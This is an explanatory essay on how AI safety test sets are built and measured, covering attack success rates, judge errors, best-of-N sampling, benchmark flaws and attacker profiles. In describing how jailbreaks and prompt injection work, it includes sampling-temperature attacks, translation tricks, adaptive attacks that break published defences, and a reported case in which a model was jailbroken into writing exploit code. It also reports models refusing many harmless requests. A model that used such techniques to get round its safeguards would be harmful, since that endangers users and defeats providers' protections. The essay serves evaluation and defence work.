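# Building AI safety test sets from what attackers can afford

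## What a safety test set measures

A safety test set is a collection of requests or whole conversations that testers run against an AI system to learn how it behaves when someone tries to misuse it. Companies that offer large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, add safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with harm. For one of its 2026 models, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers), limits on access, training that teaches the model to decline, and monitoring after the event. A jailbreak is an input crafted to make a model comply with a request its safeguards should block. A monitor is a system that checks users' requests, a model's outputs or whole accounts for signs of misuse.

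In a misuse test, the tester sends harmful requests in plain words and counts how many the model carries out. In a jailbreak test, the tester disguises or alters those requests first. In a monitor test, the tester mixes misuse into ordinary traffic and counts how much of the misuse the monitor flags and how many innocent users it flags.

Suppose a company forbids its model to write fake customer reviews. A test case could be the request "Write five reviews of my kettle, as if from five different buyers." For a jailbreak test, the red team (the people or programs assigned to attack the system) might present the request as a scene in a novel. A judge, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. Five usable reviews count and a refusal does not, but a paragraph on what makes reviews persuasive could be judged either way. The usual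 summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals that the red team achieved under a stated rule for counting attempts. Because ASR is measured per goal, a red team that needs forty tries to get its kettle reviews can still be counted as achieving one goal out of one.

Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe a full test of this sort at GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, in *Measuring What Matters*. They assembled 1,600 basic prompts, produced 33,600 more by applying attack templates to them, and tested two public-facing chatbots before release. A language model judged the responses, and the safety score was the share judged safe, which is one minus the ASR. They say the test represents "an average or reasonably knowledgeable user" who tries simple or common attacks. This description is a short threat model, a statement of who attacks, what they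 want, and what they can know, use and spend.

### An attack success rate is an estimate

The score on those 1,600 prompts matters as evidence about requests that users will send later. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) compares this to a clinical trial. If 65% of patients in the trial survive three years on a new drug and 40% on the old one, the percentages describe those patients, and calling the new drug better is an inference about patients outside the trial. An ASR is likewise an estimate of a population quantity, the attack success probability, and two ASRs can be compared only if the quantities they estimate can be.

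To pin that quantity down they define a probabilistic threat model with three parts, M = (s, D, C):

- s is the success criterion, a rule that returns 1 if a response to a given request really is undesirable behaviour and 0 if it is not.
- D is the goal distribution: the harmful requests of interest, each with its probability.
- C is the set of conditions, meaning the constraints, resources and information that govern the attack.

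For a single attempt with no disguise, the quantity to estimate is

α = Pr[ s(L(P), P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D,

where P is a request and L(P) is the model's response to it. In a jailbreak the attacker feeds the model an altered version of P. C settles which alterations the attacker can produce and how many of them the attacker can try, so this is the place in the definition where an attacker's budget belongs. The definition leaves it to the tester to say what the budget is.

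In an actual test, a judge stands in for s, a finite list of requests for D, and the red team's chosen methods for C.

The judge can spoil the estimate even when everything else is in order. Write t for the share of true successes that the judge recognises and f for the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then the ASR will on average come out at

t·α + f·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true α of 0.5 and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models, one gets an expected ASR of 0.6 and the other 0.46. Judging errors can produce far larger gaps in practice. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated 50 harmful requests into less common languages and gave them to three small open models. A judge that only looked for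 refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the responses as successes. A language model judge, which also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 2.7%. When they read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

### Where a convenience sample breaks the link

A convenience sample is a set of test cases chosen because they were easy to obtain, not because they represent a defined population. One example is a published list of harmful requests that a tester downloads. The list has no stated relation to D, which is a separate problem from having too few test cases.

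*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that produces nothing harmful on AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If the requests were independent draws, the model's true failure rate could still be as high as 0.57%, at 95% confidence. This result is fairly good evidence against common failures, because a model that failed on 1% of such requests would pass all 520 only about 0.5% of the time. But a model that failed on one request in a thousand would pass all of them 59% of the time.

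That arithmetic applies only to requests like the ones on the list. Suppose the model fails on only one sort of request, which is almost absent from the list but makes up nearly everything that real users send. The test shows no failures, but the model fails almost constantly in use. Adding more prompts from the same source does not fix this. As Kaur points out, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless the tester adds an assumption that links the distribution of test prompts to the distribution of real requests.

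It is hard to say whether the assumption is reasonable for today's lists. Kaur compared AdvBench and another standard list, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The listed prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But those queries are ordinary use, and a list of attacks should differ from them even if it closely matches what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, so the lists' similarity to real attacks remains unmeasured.

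The same gap undermines comparisons between kinds of harm. Testers often report that a model is weaker on, say, adult content than on hate speech. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the requests in one category may simply be easier. They also found, on one list, requests that no sensible reading of a provider's policy would forbid. If the requests in both categories came from what users of a deployed system actually ask, the difference would measure how much more often the system misbehaves in one category than in the other in real use.

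Choosing attacks for convenience also breaks the link to C, and this problem is easier to overlook. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on the same 50 requests. One used a ready-made fictional scenario and allowed a single response per request. Another allowed up to 25 responses and used the model itself to help with rephrasing. A third ran 250 rounds of computation using the model's internal gradients, which are available only to someone who holds a copy of the model. They report an ASR for each method in the same table, but warn that the table does not compare the methods on equal terms. A person with a chat window and a free evening could use the fictional scenario but could not run the gradient search, though they might copy its output if someone published it. A tester who collects attacks from research papers gets whatever researchers had the equipment and patience to build,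 and readers can't tell from the resulting percentage which real attackers could do the same.

### One attempt or many

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same request can meet a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. If a request succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it succeeds at least once in K tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K.

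With p at 1%, that is about 60% after 90 tries. After 392 tries it is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that varies a model's sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged. They reported an ASR of 0.89 for it on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, against 0.31 for an established method that searches for a string of characters to append to the request. For their own method they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring program to pick the most promising one. For the established method they drew one response, at the end of its search. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds and the 0.31 estimates how often a single response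 does.

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the sampling attack with 49 responses per setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 for almost all settings, rising only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the wording is). The rate of getting at least one success climbed steadily with temperature. More randomness had raised the chance of success for many requests from almost zero to a small one, and a small chance per response adds up over 49 responses. In another experiment, they took 160 requests that Junjie Chu and colleagues had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods and sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The attack success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had scored under 0.6.

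The 0.83 should be discounted somewhat because the two teams used different judges, some of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Nguyen and colleagues removed the objection about temperature by repeating plain requests at 0.8, the default of a popular program for running open models. On a single try, Llama 2 7B answered none of their 50 requests. Over 100 tries each, their stricter judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. The refusal-phrase judge put it at 100%, which illustrates that repetition gives the judge, as well as the model, more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly marks 1% of responses as successes, independently each time, would report success on 63% of requests after 100 tries, even if the model never complied.

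A tester also cannot run each request once and compute the ASR for more tries, because requests differ in how often they succeed. Two models could both have a single-try ASR of 10%, where the first complies with every request 10% of the time and the second always complies with 10% of the requests and never with the rest. After 50 tries, the ASR is above 99% for the first model and still 10% for the second. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how much these differences affect forecasts. They ran each request 100 times, applied the formula above to each request's observed success rate, and predicted the ASR at 1,000 tries. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average and were mostly too low, because a request with no successes in 100 tries is predicted never to succeed, even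 if its true rate is one in 500. When they modelled the spread of success rates across requests, the average error fell to 1.7 points. They add that the fitted spread may change with the chosen set of requests, so the problem of D applies here too.

The number of tries a test allows can change which attack looks best. Feng and colleagues found that random changes to letters and capitals did worse against GPT-4.1-mini than a purpose-trained attack model on the first try, but better by the fifteenth. At 1,000 tries, the success rate was 93% for the random changes and 75% for the attack model.

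Testers must also decide what counts as a separate attempt and how many attempts must succeed. Attempts have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that its testers mistakenly sent the same text a hundred times to a model with its randomness switched off, which made the hundred attempts nearly equivalent to one. A tester may also care about whether an attack works reliably rather than whether it works once. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts succeed, so the ASR falls as k grows, whereas under the usual rule it rises.

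The right rule depends on the attacker. At-least-once-in-392 is a sensible measure for an attacker who can automate requests, recognise a good answer among hundreds of bad ones, and avoid being banned. It would badly overstate the risk from someone who tries twice and gives up. A tester who chooses K is therefore making a claim about C, even if they don't state it.

### Existence, effort and expected harm

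In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two AI models for more than two weeks because of a single jailbreak. According to the company's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5, within three days of its release, to identify software vulnerabilities and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it suspended Fable 5 and a sister model for everyone. Anthropic did not deny the bypass, but replied that less capable models already on offer could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code. Although this account comes from an interested party, it shows that the two sides were addressing different questions, namely whether a bypass exists and how much harm to expect from it. A third question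 is how much effort an attacker needs to find the bypass.

A red team needs only one reproducible success to show that a hole exists. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. The test cases don't have to be representative, so a contrived prompt works as well as a typical one. The strongest available attacker is the best choice, because the aim is to find the hole before anyone else does. Kaur uses odds to explain why finding a hole is more informative than finding none. If a procedure reports a false success with probability 1%, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by a hundred, but finding no successes when they are rare leaves those odds about the same.

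To measure effort, the tester needs people or programs whose skill, access and persistence match those in C, and a unit for measuring their effort. A representative spread of goals matters less, though Feng's results suggest that effort varies a good deal between requests, so testing only a handful of goals could mislead. By Kaur's definition, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous reply, has run one trial, and a second trial requires starting again from scratch.

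Expected harm is the most demanding of the three to measure. It is roughly a sum over kinds of attack, where each term multiplies how often attackers try that kind, the chance that they succeed within their means, and the harm the model adds when they do. The tester needs representative goals and attackers, or weights that correct for their absence, and an ASR supplies at most the chance of success. The harm the model adds depends on what else attackers could use. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores this "capability gain" separately from the breadth of the technique, the effort of turning it into an attack, and the ease of obtaining it. One of its worked examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw,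 but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a similar rating, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Such scales grade jailbreaks that somebody has already found, and they don't include how many people are trying or what those people can afford.

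## How today's test sets are collected

Testers of language models rarely draw their cases at random from a defined population. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025; not the Singapore paper with a similar title) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles about benchmarks, which are published test sets with a scoring rule. Of these benchmarks, 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were easy to get, another 27.0% took some of their items from such datasets, and only 7.0% relied entirely on random sampling. The review covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the shares among safety tests could differ.

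Safety testers get their cases from six main sources: researchers' own lists, crowdworkers, public contests, logs of real chats, language models and hired experts. Apart from some of the people whose chats were logged, hardly anyone who writes these cases wants to use the answers. They write for a publication, a fee or a prize, and the reward affects how hard they try and which attackers they resemble.

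### Who writes the cases, and why

Junjie Chu and colleagues compared jailbreak methods using 160 requests, a typical researchers' list. They took 16 categories of forbidden use from the policies of large AI providers and developed ten requests for each. Equal numbers make the results easy to tabulate, but real users are very unlikely to ask for help with political lobbying exactly as often as they ask for adult content. The requests are mostly single, undisguised questions, so they resemble the first attempt of someone who knows nothing about jailbreaks.

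Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, doubt that the requests on researchers' lists resemble those of even a beginner. They counted the most common phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many that make bad intent obvious, such as "without getting caught". They argue that even a barely capable criminal rarely writes like this, because the wording makes a refusal more likely. Both work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI. They base this claim on general literature about deception and computer attacks, not on records of what misusers type, and some beginners may well be that blunt.

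Crowdworkers, who do short paid jobs online, were an important source of test items between 2020 and 2022. In the best-known set, from 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had them talk to chatbots and try to draw out harmful statements. A crowdworker has no use for the answer and little reason to spend a week on one goal. The most similar real attacker is a user who baits a chatbot out of curiosity. Current models handle most of what these workers tried. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that includes the set. On this set and two others, the models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, so the scores do very little to distinguish them.

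Public contests attract more persistent people. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a website where participants compete for money by breaking AI models' safeguards. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The task was indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an AI agent will come across while working for someone else. About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's online community, and the top performer on the original version was a lawyer from Melbourne. In the first contest, in 2024, participants broke the safeguards of some open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took them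 many hours, but they usually succeeded within about a day.

These contestants resemble skilled hobbyists with spare time. Unlike criminals, they can attack without being banned, and the organiser picks their goals. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents demand more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to carry them out. This makes it hard to compare one year's contest with the next, because a lower success rate could come from stronger models or weaker contestants.

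Logs of real chats contain what people typed for their own purposes. WildChat is a large public collection of these logs, from users who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to a chatbot. Because the chats would be shared, anyone planning a serious crime had good reason not to use that chatbot. *TRACE*, a test set for filters released by Wu, Chen and colleagues in August 2026, takes only its innocent prompts from WildChat. Its harmful prompts come from S-Eval, an earlier set that applies ten attack strategies to requests in nine categories of risk. A filter could therefore score well on TRACE partly by distinguishing the writing style of real users from that of standard attacks.

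Companies have much better logs than WildChat, since they see every attempt to misuse their own systems. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they evaluate their own products with red teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. The sample is small, but the preference is easy to understand. Outsiders can't check these private test sets, and they see only what companies choose to publish about criminals' prompts.

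Language models can also write the cases. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, describe a system that produces a new set on demand:

1. It retrieves a documented incident from a public database of harm involving AI.
2. A language model writes new harmful requests based on that incident.
3. Automatic checks discard requests that are off topic, badly written or wrongly labelled.
4. A small panel of other models answers the requests, and the results steer the next round of writing.
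5. A selection program picks the final set from everything that survived.

In the last step, the program gives most weight to requests that divide the models. If a share p of the models handles a request safely, the request scores p(1 − p) on this measure, which is highest when p is one half. This is a good way to rank models, but a request that every model refuses scores zero however often attackers send it. The final mix therefore depends more on what separates models than on what people are trying to do with them.

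Hired experts put the most effort into each case. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) comes from Scale AI, another supplier of data and tests to AI companies. Experienced red-teamers wrote its 500 requests about weapons, political violence and crime in the spring of 2025. A writer first probed several leading models with jailbreak tactics, then composed a single message to get past them, which another expert reviewed. Each request has a harmless counterpart, such as a request for making aspirin paired with one for a chemical weapon. Each also comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions for judging the answer.

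Knight and colleagues say that their writers lack the specialised knowledge of malicious actors. The attacks in the set therefore resemble those of someone who is good at jailbreaking but less good at chemistry or fraud. The set is also weighted towards tricks that worked on the models available that spring. To avoid singling out one company, the writers divided their probing roughly evenly among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers.

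### What these sets do well

A fixed set puts the same questions to every model, so differences in scores can't come from the questions. Knight and colleagues ran theirs on 26 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14 out of 100, but refused 22% of the innocent twins. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, had a risk score of 78 and refused fewer than 1% of the twins. Without the twins, the Claude model would simply have looked best. Three language models judged the responses and agreed with human judges 89% of the time, so anyone can test a new model without hiring experts again.

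Rankings from fixed test sets also carry over to new requests to some extent. Deniz and colleagues compared how 24 models ranked on older fixed tests and on freshly generated requests, using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (reversed order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same order). For the seven fixed tests that measure refusal of harmful requests, τ was 0.67, so the old and new rankings agreed on about five in six pairs of models. Fixed tests may therefore be enough for a company that only wants to know which of two models refuses more reliably.

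Publishing a test set is useful in itself. One developer who spoke to Li and colleagues thought people could use safety benchmarks to hold companies to account by a measure the companies had not shaped. Outsiders can also look for flaws in a published set, and they found most of the defects described below, but they cannot do this for a company's private logs.

A varied crowd can find failures that nobody thought to look for, whereas a test set built from a description of attackers covers only the attackers and methods that the description's author imagined. A threat model would probably not have included a Melbourne lawyer, for example. Researchers' lists of risks have the same weakness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for predefined, well-understood risks. Another 33 look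 into risks that people anticipate but don't yet understand well, and two are aimed at wholly unforeseen behaviour.

There is some direct evidence that crowds find attacks that automated searches miss. For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded every time. A scenario counted as broken if any contestant broke it, so the result reflects the best of several hundred people rather than a typical contestant.

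### Defects that better sampling would cure

Duplicates are the simplest defect. Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of the requests in AdvBench were near-identical to at least one other at a strict similarity threshold. At a looser threshold, only about 11% counted as unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, 16% at the looser threshold, though the matching mathematics sample had only 3.5%.

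Near-copies make a test look more precise than it is. Kaur's upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate treats the 520 requests in AdvBench as independent. If they carry only as much information as 100 independent requests (an effective sample size of 100), the limit rises to about 3%. Removing duplicates or drawing the requests from a wider pool would fix this.

Averaging over unlike harms is another sampling problem. Of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. People who want free song lyrics are different attackers from people who want a pathogen, and a model could be strict with one group and lax with the other. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single trait, a general tendency to refuse, could explain which models passed which items. They fitted statistical models to part of the results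 and predicted the rest. The best version with one trait had a prediction error (log-loss, lower is better) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a version with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and copyright requests. HarmBench's overall score therefore blends several kinds of behaviour, in proportions that nobody chose to match real attacks.

When Deniz and colleagues added two tests for harmful language in a model's output to the seven tests of refusal, agreement with their fresh requests, measured by τ, fell from 0.67 to −0.016, or effectively none.

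Testers can report each harm separately, or weight the harms by how often they occur. For each category of harm, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of test requests that a model fails to refuse by the category's frequency in real use. They illustrate this with frequencies from WildChat and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024 that refused more than 80% of the test requests in all four categories they considered. Their formula gives about 7 harmful answers per 100,000 queries for hate speech and 9 per 1,000 for sexual content, a 130-fold difference. (Their published table has a lower figure for sexual content, but its own entries, 0.152 and 0.0593, multiply to 0.009.) The method assumes that the model refuses real requests in a category as often as it refuses the test requests, which could easily be false.

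Test sets may also omit whole kinds of attack. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 research papers for *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, probably the broadest audit of coverage so far. They then built a grid of 24 cells. Its four rows are the attacker's goals: obtaining harmful output, hijacking a system's tools, stealing information and disrupting a service. Its six columns are classes of technique, such as persuasion or disguised text.

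HarmBench covers four of the 24 cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which are sets of attacks on AI agents, cover the same two additional cells, bringing the total to six. AdvBench and two other well-known lists add no more. None of the six sets tests disruption of service, for example by inputs that make a model run up a large computing bill, although one published attack of this kind made a model produce 46 times as much text.

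The 25% figure depends on how attacks are sorted and counted. Five of the 24 cells contain no attack in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, yet one of those five is among the six cells counted as covered, so the sorting is evidently rough. Counting types of attack instead of cells raises coverage to about 80%. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because the number of attack types in a cell reflects what researchers like to study. That is a fair objection, but there is no more reason to think that weighting every cell equally reflects what attackers do. For example, one column of the grid concerns a model's internals, and a gap there is serious in a test of attackers who hold a copy of the model but much less so in a test of ordinary users. Iyer and colleagues also say that a benchmark for service disruption would have to specify the attacker's budget, for instance in queries per minute.

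Better sampling also requires a suitable pool of prompts. Wu and colleagues divided the prompts in their two source sets into 20 groups by language and kind of risk, then drew 1% of each group at random, for a total of 1,993 prompts. The procedure is sound, but the sample reflects whatever the makers of the source sets happened to collect.

### Defects that come from bad labels

A larger or better-drawn sample does not correct wrong labels. Chouldechova and colleagues compared requests on Chu's list with the rules they supposedly break and found some to be harmless, such as "What are some tips for successfully using adult dating apps?" in the adult category. They also checked each of the ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the original study. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, might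 break it in seven, and would not break it in two.

The problem is mostly how the prompts are phrased. Many of the ten begin with "Can you" and give no details of the campaign, so a model can truthfully reply that it can help and ask for more information, without writing any campaign material. Others ask how a person could use AI in a campaign. Whether such general advice breaks the policy depends on how one reads the word "facilitate" in it.

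Such labels distort the results based on them. When Chu and colleagues sent the 160 requests without any jailbreak, one response each, between 31% and 52% were counted as successes, depending on the model. In some categories the rate was between 80% and 94%. Much of this is more likely to come from models answering harmless questions than from the models being very unsafe. Chu and colleagues also reported that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did best in the political category, with a success rate above 80% despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Only one of the ten requests in that category was a clear violation, so the rate is poor evidence of how well the ban works, and weighting the requests by how often real attackers send them would not fix that.

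Developers can fix this by rewriting or removing the faulty requests and spelling out what counts as a harmful answer. FORTRESS defines harm separately for each request, using questions such as whether the answer gives specific quantities. This takes a lot of work, and experts may still disagree. A developer of a mental health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what is harmful, and that his team needed several group discussions and rounds of labelling. Other developers in the same interviews thought disagreement was worth recording, because people really do differ about what is safe.

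Many test makers save effort by having language models do the labelling. In TRACE, three models vote on whether each text is safe, and people step in only when no model in the majority can quote a passage that supports its verdict. If all three models make the same mistake, the wrong label stays in the set. Few benchmarks rate how bad a harmful answer would be. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of the 210 benchmarks they examined distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

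### Defects that come from fixed attacks

Testing a defence against a set of old attacks can show that it stops those attacks, but not whether it would stop an attacker who studies the defence and changes tactics. Nasr and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against this kind of attacker. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, typically against fixed sets of attacks or general-purpose automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which a person or program proposes an attack, sees how the defended system responds, revises the attack and tries again.

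Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two defences that add or mark text to keep a model on its task had let through as little as 1% of the attacks in a fixed set, but adaptive attacks beat both over 95% of the time. For a model that its developers had trained to resist injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. One filter did somewhat better, letting through 71% of the adaptive attacks.

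Nobody could have predicted these results by reweighting the fixed sets, because the attacks that broke the defences were not in them. A larger sample of past attacks would have had the same limitation. The tester has to search for new attacks each time the defence changes, which loses much of the ease and comparability that make fixed sets attractive. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against using their figures to rank the 12 defences.

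Fixed sets also lose value once they are public, because their prompts can end up in the training data of later models, which then pass without being any safer against other requests. Knight and colleagues keep part of FORTRESS private for this reason. Deniz and colleagues point out that even without such leaks, scores near 100% can hide differences between models. The smallest and largest models in Google's Gemma 3 family scored 1.1 percentage points apart on the fixed tests, but on the fresh requests the smallest responded safely 93.8% of the time and the largest 85.5%. Some of that larger gap may come from the selection step, which favours requests that models handle differently.

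How much this matters depends on the attacker. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum and gives up when it fails is not adapting, so a set of recently published jailbreaks is a fair test of what they can do. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their own attacks had unusual advantages. The search program received the confidence score of any filter it attacked, which ordinary users don't normally see. The researchers also deliberately assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not offer real security. That is a reasonable standard for a defence presented as robust, but it doesn't show how many real attackers could do the same. The number may not be small, since the contestants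 broke every defence they faced with only limited information about the systems.

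## Describing attackers by skill, time, money, access and data

An attacker profile describes one type of attacker by skill, time, money, access, data and computing power. Testers use it to set the conditions for testing whether such an attacker could break a defence, so it needs to be specific. One example is "one person who has written jailbreaks before and has two weeks, five accounts and no copy of the model". From this, a tester can decide whom to hire, when to stop them and which attacks to leave out. "A sophisticated criminal" is too vague, because two testers would read it differently.

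### Scoring attacks with points

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Its evaluators rate each attack by its "attack potential", which is roughly the effort and resources that the attack demands. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
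| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month, then rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

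The evaluator adds up the points. A total of 0 to 9 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything above that as Beyond High.

In a worked example from the methodology, users log in to a terminal with a number of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 3456 are banned. If a user picks four digits, there are 5,026 possible numbers. The terminal locks at the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can keep making five guesses every five minutes. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours.

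The time scores 1 point because it is more than a day and less than a week. The attacker needs no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment, so those three factors score 0. The window of opportunity is harder to score. Common Criteria describes the access as easy, which is worth 1 point and would make the total 2, but the printed total is 1. By the scheme's definitions, easy access lasts less than a day, so 42 hours at the terminal should count as moderate and bring the total to 5. The example also rates the result "below Basic", which is not in the table of bands. The discrepancy doesn't change the outcome here, because all these totals fall in the Basic band and a product that someone can break with a Basic attack fails at every level of certification. But a difference of four points could easily move a harder attack into another band.

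The scheme also works in reverse, which is closer to what the maker of a test set needs. Before the evaluation, the product's developer lists the attacks that must not succeed, scores each one, and takes the highest score as the level of resistance to claim. A tester of AI safeguards could score every known class of attack and include in the test set those that an attacker with a given profile could carry out.

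The level also determines how widely the evaluator must look for attacks. For the two lowest levels of assessment, the evaluator needs to know what appears in public bulletins and security mailing lists. From the third level up, the evaluator must also search conference papers and university theses. Many jailbreak test sets instead start from research papers, whichever attacker they are meant to represent.

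Suppose a proficient person takes three weeks to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. They use public information and an ordinary computer, and have to spread the work over several sessions because the provider bans accounts it catches. This attack might score 4 points for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for a moderate window of opportunity, and the total of 11 would make it Enhanced-Basic. If they then post the jailbreak on a forum, a layman can copy it in minutes, for a total of 0 or 1.

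The smartcard industry deals with this problem by scoring an attack twice, once for working it out (identification) and once for repeating it on another card (exploitation). Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, compare the two systems. In the smartcard version, time adds 1 to 6 points for identification and 3 to 10 for exploitation, so an attack that takes months to repeat is rated much harder than one that took months only to invent. According to the slides, remote attacks and attacks that scale matter far more for connected devices than for cards. Jailbreaks are remote and easy to copy, so a profile should distinguish what an attacker can invent from what they can reuse.

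The totals can also hide differences between attackers. An expert who needs a month and a layman who needs three months both score 10 points, but a tester would have to recruit very different people to imitate them. Keeping the five scores is therefore better than reporting only their sum. Common Criteria also acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, makes one such adjustment by treating the number of samples an attacker can get as a separate factor. AI testers would have to make their own adjustments, for example by adding training data as a factor.

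Common Criteria gives no points for motivation. It explains that motivation can refer to the likelihood of an attack, the value of the target, or the resources an attacker is willing to commit, and that probabilities are hard to derive from it. An attack potential score therefore measures what an attack requires, not how many people will try it.

### Starting from real groups

Banks base their attacker profiles on threat intelligence. In 2018 the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published TIBER-EU, a framework for attacking a bank's live systems with its consent. A threat intelligence firm first studies which criminal or state groups are likely to target that bank and how they operate. The firm turns its findings into scenarios, which a red team carries out without the knowledge of the bank's defenders. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has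 applied since January 2025, requires such tests of financial firms that the authorities select, normally at least once every three years. The detailed rules require at least three scenarios and at least 12 weeks of active attack, and at most one scenario may be based on a threat that nobody has observed yet.

Even a 12-week red team can't fully imitate a group that spends a year on its target and ignores the law. If the team gets stuck, the few bank employees who know about the test may give it a "leg-up", such as login details that a patient attacker would probably have stolen eventually. The test report then records that help. This is a sensible way to make up for the team's limited resources, though somebody has to judge what the real group would have managed on its own.

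The method depends on good intelligence. Investigators have many past bank intrusions to learn from, but much less is public about who attacks AI safeguards and how. Where such records are missing, experts can estimate tiers of attackers instead. Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, did this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They were concerned with the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and described five levels of operation:

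1. An amateur who spends several days and up to $1,000.
2. A capable professional who spends several weeks and up to $10,000.
3. Ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to $1 million.
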